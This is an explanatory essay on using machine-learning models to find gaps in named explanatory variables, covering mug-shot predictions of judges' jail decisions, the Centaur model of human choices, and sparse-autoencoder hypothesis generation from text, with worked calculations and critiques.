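People who learn to sort passages the way a language model does can't easily check whether its grouping is a good one. If a model predicts people's behaviour, its distinctions can be checked against what they actually do. If it predicts better than all the variables researchers have named, those variables probably leave something out.

### Judges and mug shots

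Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, studied how judges in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, decide whether to jail defendants before trial. By law, the decision should depend on predicted risk. The economists trained a network to predict the decision from the mug shot alone. The judges jailed 23.3% of defendants overall, but the rate was 20.4 percentage points higher in the quarter with the highest predicted chance of jail than in the quarter with the lowest. The gap between people arrested for violent and nonviolent crimes was only 4.8 points.

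A fuller model also used the charge, prior record, age and gender. To compare the two, Ludwig and Mullainathan used the AUC, which is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen jailed defendant above a randomly chosen released one. Guessing scores 0.5, the mug shot alone scored 0.625 and the fuller model scored 0.780, so the mug shot's share of the predictive signal is

(0.625 − 0.5) / (0.780 − 0.5) ≈ 45%

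The figure is 27% when measured by R², the share of variation explained. But even the fuller model explained only 11% of the variation in the judges' decisions.

To check whether the network had only learned what people already knew, the economists collected each defendant's gender, age, race and skin tone, along with ratings of how attractive, competent, dominant and trustworthy the face looked. They also paid people to guess which of two defendants a judge had jailed, in case people could recognise something they couldn't describe. The guesses were right only 51.4% of the time. Together, these variables explained 22.3% of the variation in the network's predictions, and gender alone explained 19.5%.

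To find out what else the network was using, Ludwig and Mullainathan needed pairs of faces that differed almost only in the features that affected its prediction. They trained another network to generate realistic mug shots, then gradually changed a generated face so that its predicted chance of jail rose, for example from 13% to 41%. They first tried this "morphing" on a network that predicted age. People picked the older face 97.8% of the time, and 81.5% of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour.

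For the jail predictions, 54 people each studied 50 pairs of faces, guessed which face had the higher prediction and learned whether they were right. After 30 pairs, they were right 67% of the time. Nearly 40% of them then named the same feature, which the economists called "well-groomed". The economists had asked outsiders to name the feature because researchers who look for patterns in unfamiliar pictures may see what they want to see. Separate raters then scored real mug shots for grooming, and the network's predictions were lower for better-groomed defendants.

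To hold grooming roughly constant, the economists then trained a new predictor on pairs of jailed and released defendants who matched in grooming and skin tone. They used it to make new morphs, and this time about 22% of the comments described a wide or full face, which the economists called "heavy-faced". Heavy-faced defendants were less likely to go to jail.

### How much the new names explained

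Adding the two named features to the known variables raised the share of variation explained in the network's predictions from 22.3% to 27.3%. Some of the remaining 73% is probably error, since the predictions can vary for reasons unrelated to judges. But the photographs also contain something unnamed that helps predict who goes to jail, because adding the network's prediction to all the named variables raised the explained variation in the judges' actual decisions from 2.2% to 3.9%.

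The two named features also mattered in real decisions. Jail rates differed by 5.5 percentage points between the best-groomed and worst-groomed quarters of defendants, and by 7 points between the most and least heavy-faced quarters. In a separate experiment, people playing judge were more likely to jail defendants whose faces the economists morphed to look less groomed or less heavy. This suggests that appearance itself affects such choices, although the participants weren't judges.

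Fifteen staff members at a public defender's office and a legal aid society seemed largely unaware of these features. When asked what mattered in defendants' appearance, they mentioned grooming a few times and something like a heavy face once. Even so, in this small sample, their guesses explained about 1.7% of the variation in judges' decisions, as did the network's predictions. The two together explained 3.4%, so the staff and the network were using mostly different information.

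English speakers already know what "well-groomed" means, and "heavy-faced" needs little explanation. The new finding was the connection between these features and jail, which the staff and earlier researchers had missed. To find out whether the morphs taught people anything beyond the two names, researchers could give new participants only the names and test them on the same pairs. If those participants scored well below 67%, the morphs would have conveyed something that the names left out.

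### Gaps in theories of choice

Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) used neural networks to look for gaps in theories of how people make risky choices, such as between a sure $50 and a coin flip for $110. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, they fitted networks to a very large set of these choices. They constrained some networks to follow the form of existing theories and gave others more freedom. The freer networks predicted people's choices better, which showed that the theories had left out something predictable. One omission was that the value people place on a gamble can depend on the alternative.

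That approach needed a large new dataset for one kind of decision. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built a single model, Centaur, for many kinds of decision. They rewrote 160 psychology experiments as text, including more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on the resulting dataset, Psych-101. They trained only a small set of added weights, equal to 0.15% of the model's parameters, and the only training objective was to predict people's responses.

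Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on the 10% of participants they had left out of training. On average, it assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made, compared with 56% for the original Llama and 57% for models psychologists had designed for particular experiments. (These averages are geometric means, calculated from the reported log-likelihoods.) Centaur beat the psychologists' models in all but one experiment. It also predicted choices better than those models when the story in a familiar experiment was changed from spaceships to magic carpets, and in an experiment with three options when the closest training experiments had two.

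### Turning Centaur's successes into a readable model

Centaur is too complicated to explain anyone's choices, but its predictions can show where a simpler explanation fails. Binz and colleagues tried this on an experiment in which people chose between two products. Four experts, some more reliable than others, had each rated both products as good or bad.

The researchers first asked DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons before it answers, to explain the choices. It proposed that people pick the product with more good ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. This strategy fitted the choices better than the three in the original study. It scored 181.7 on the Akaike information criterion, which penalises both poor fit and extra adjustable numbers, so lower scores are better. Centaur scored 72.5.

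The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the proposed strategy didn't. In all of them, the person had chosen the product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert liked it (or so it seemed). So they replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of two strategies. An earlier version of the paper, *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024), gives the equation, in which a product's score is

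σ × (1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125) · x + (1 − σ) × (1, 1, 1, 1) · x

Here x lists the four ratings, starting with the most reliable expert's, with 1 for good and 0 for bad. The number σ is fitted to each person and shows how much that person favours the reliable experts. Suppose only the best expert likes product A, and only the two least reliable experts like product B. DeepSeek's strategy picks B, by two ratings to one. With σ = 0.8, the new scores are

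A: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1

B: 0.8 × (0.25 + 0.125) + 0.2 × 2 = 0.7

so the person will probably choose A. The new model scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur.

Binz and colleagues conclude that people combine simple strategies rather than adding up weighted ratings, as the original study had suggested. But their equation is itself a weighted sum. With σ = 0.8, it gives the four experts weights of 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, whereas the original study's version used 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 for everyone. The result could equally well mean that people weigh the experts more unequally than psychologists had assumed, and that the degree varies from person to person. Ordinary English can express both descriptions, and the original equation lacked only an adjustable number.

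The researchers also compared the revised model with its rivals on the same participants whose choices had led to the revision. The Akaike criterion corrects for the extra number σ, but not for choosing the form of the equation after looking at the data. Testing the revised model on new participants would be more convincing.

### Does Centaur capture cognition?

Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of cognition, but critics doubt this. *Not Even Wrong* (2025), one of the critical papers, still credits Centaur with bringing data from many experiments into one format and sparing researchers the work of designing a model for each experiment.

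*Not Even Wrong: On the Limits of Prediction as Explanation in Cognitive Science* raises the main objection, that a model can predict a choice without arriving at it as a person does.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that hidden regularities in Psych-101 may explain some of Centaur's success. For example, if participants often repeat their previous answer, a model can predict many answers by copying the last one, whatever the experiment is about.

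Copying is unlikely to explain all of Centaur's behaviour. When it played a gambling game using only its own earlier choices, it earned about as much as people do (54.1 points on average, compared with 52.8). In another test, it predicted people's choices with 64% accuracy but those of an artificial player with only 35%. Its behaviour resembles ours in some ways, but a mechanism different from ours could produce that behaviour.

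Centaur only has to predict behaviour well to expose gaps in a theory, even if it doesn't think like a person. The objection about regularities matters more. If Centaur predicts better than a theory because it has learned that bored participants keep pressing the same key, researchers who study the gap will learn about boredom rather than how people choose products.

### Hypotheses from text

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) developed a similar method for text, called HypotheSAEs. They train a sparse autoencoder on numerical summaries of the texts, select the features that best predict an outcome, and have GPT-4o label them. Each label is a hypothesis, which another model tests by applying the label to new texts. The finding about surprise and headlines that Peng and colleagues use as an example came from this method.

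The researchers generated 20 hypotheses for each of three outcomes: which of two headlines got more clicks, how many stars a restaurant review gave, and which party a speaker in Congress belonged to. On new texts, 45 of the 60 hypotheses made a statistically significant contribution to predicting the outcome, compared with at most 24 for any of the three other methods. Fifteen of the 45 concerned headlines. Readers clicked more often on headlines that mentioned surprise or an embarrassing situation, and less often on headlines about helping a community.

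These results refine other researchers' earlier finding that negative words attract clicks, because "embarrassing situation" is more specific than "negative". Adding the 15 new hypotheses to five from an earlier study raised the AUC for predicting clicks from 0.59 to 0.70. But GPT-4o wrote all the labels in ordinary English, so the method can reveal an unexpected use for a familiar concept much more easily than it can reveal a concept that has no word.

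Movva and colleagues also worked out how much a poor label can cost. They define a feature's separation as the difference in the average outcome between texts that activate it and texts that don't. A label's separation is the same difference between texts that fit the label and texts that don't. For outcomes between 0 and 1, they prove that

label's separation ≥ feature's separation − δ

δ = (1 − the lower of precision and recall) / (the lower of the shares of texts without the label and without the feature)

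Precision and recall measure how closely the label matches the feature. Suppose a feature has a separation of 0.20, and the feature and its label are each absent from 95% of texts. If precision and recall are both 0.95, δ is 0.05/0.95 ≈ 0.05, so the label's separation must be at least about 0.15. If they are both 0.70, δ is about 0.32, which is larger than 0.20, so the formula doesn't guarantee that the label has any separation.

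A feature is therefore worth a closer look if it predicts well on new texts but its best label doesn't. Movva and colleagues note that either no faithful description exists or the labelling model failed to find one. The 15 hypotheses that failed would be a natural place to start, although some may have failed only because they overlapped with others.

### Studying what the names leave over

In all these studies, researchers examine what remains after they account for the variables they can name. If a network's prediction is that a defendant has a 60% chance of jail, and a prediction based only on the named variables is 25%, the remainder is 35 percentage points. The procedure has five steps, which researchers carried out differently across the studies.

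| Step | Judges | Centaur | HypotheSAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the behaviour | Network trained on mug shots | Fine-tuned language model | Features that predict the outcome |
| Subtract what has a name | Match defendants on grooming and skin tone | Compare with a readable strategy | Control for earlier findings |
| Show examples of the rest | Pairs of morphed faces | Choices that only Centaur predicted well | Texts that activate a feature strongly or weakly |
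| Name the difference | Outside participants | The researchers | GPT-4o |
| Test the name | New raters and real decisions | The same participants | New texts |

HypotheSAEs normally accounts for known variables only at the end, to check whether a finding is new. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) accounts for them earlier, when the method selects features. This can reveal effects that cancel out in the full dataset. For example, criticism of government spending might come mostly from one party in debates about welfare and from the other in debates about defence.

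### One missing concept or many small effects

Many small influences can leave as large a remainder as one important concept that nobody has named. Suppose 10% of the variation in some behaviour is predictable but unexplained. A single missing concept that accounted for all of it would have a correlation of √0.10 ≈ 0.32 with the behaviour. A hundred equal, unrelated influences could also add up to 10%, each with a correlation of √0.001 ≈ 0.03. A network that had learned all hundred would predict just as well as one that had learned the single concept, and each influence might already have an ordinary name.

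The headline results look like the sum of many small effects. Each of the 15 significant hypotheses had an AUC between 0.51 and 0.58 by itself, while the full set of 20 reached 0.69. In the study of judges, each of the two newly named features raised the explained share of the network's predictions by about 2.5 percentage points. At that rate, explaining the other 73% would take about 29 more features, assuming none of it is error. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) therefore recommends generating and testing many hypotheses together.

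Imprecise measurement also leaves a remainder, even when researchers have found the right word. Two people's grooming ratings of the same mug shot had a correlation of only 0.14. The economists averaged about 10.8 ratings per photograph in the data they used for testing, and a standard formula gives the reliability of such an average:

(10.8 × 0.14) / (1 + 9.8 × 0.14) ≈ 0.64

Grooming alone explained 2.5% of the variation in the network's predictions. With perfectly reliable ratings, this would rise to about 3.9% (0.025/0.64), so noise in the ratings can't account for most of the variation that grooming leaves unexplained.

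A remainder can also come from fitting one rule to people who follow different rules. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) fitted a separate model to each judge and found that short, readable formulas captured most of their decisions, although some judges differed substantially from others. If one judge cares mainly about prior arrests and another about the current charge, a single formula for both will fit badly. The difference between the judges would look like something unexplained about the defendants.

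Evidence for a single missing concept would need to show that one new variable removes much of the remainder, across different groups of people and in new data. If the concept also lacks a word, examples from the remainder should teach it better than the best short descriptions do.
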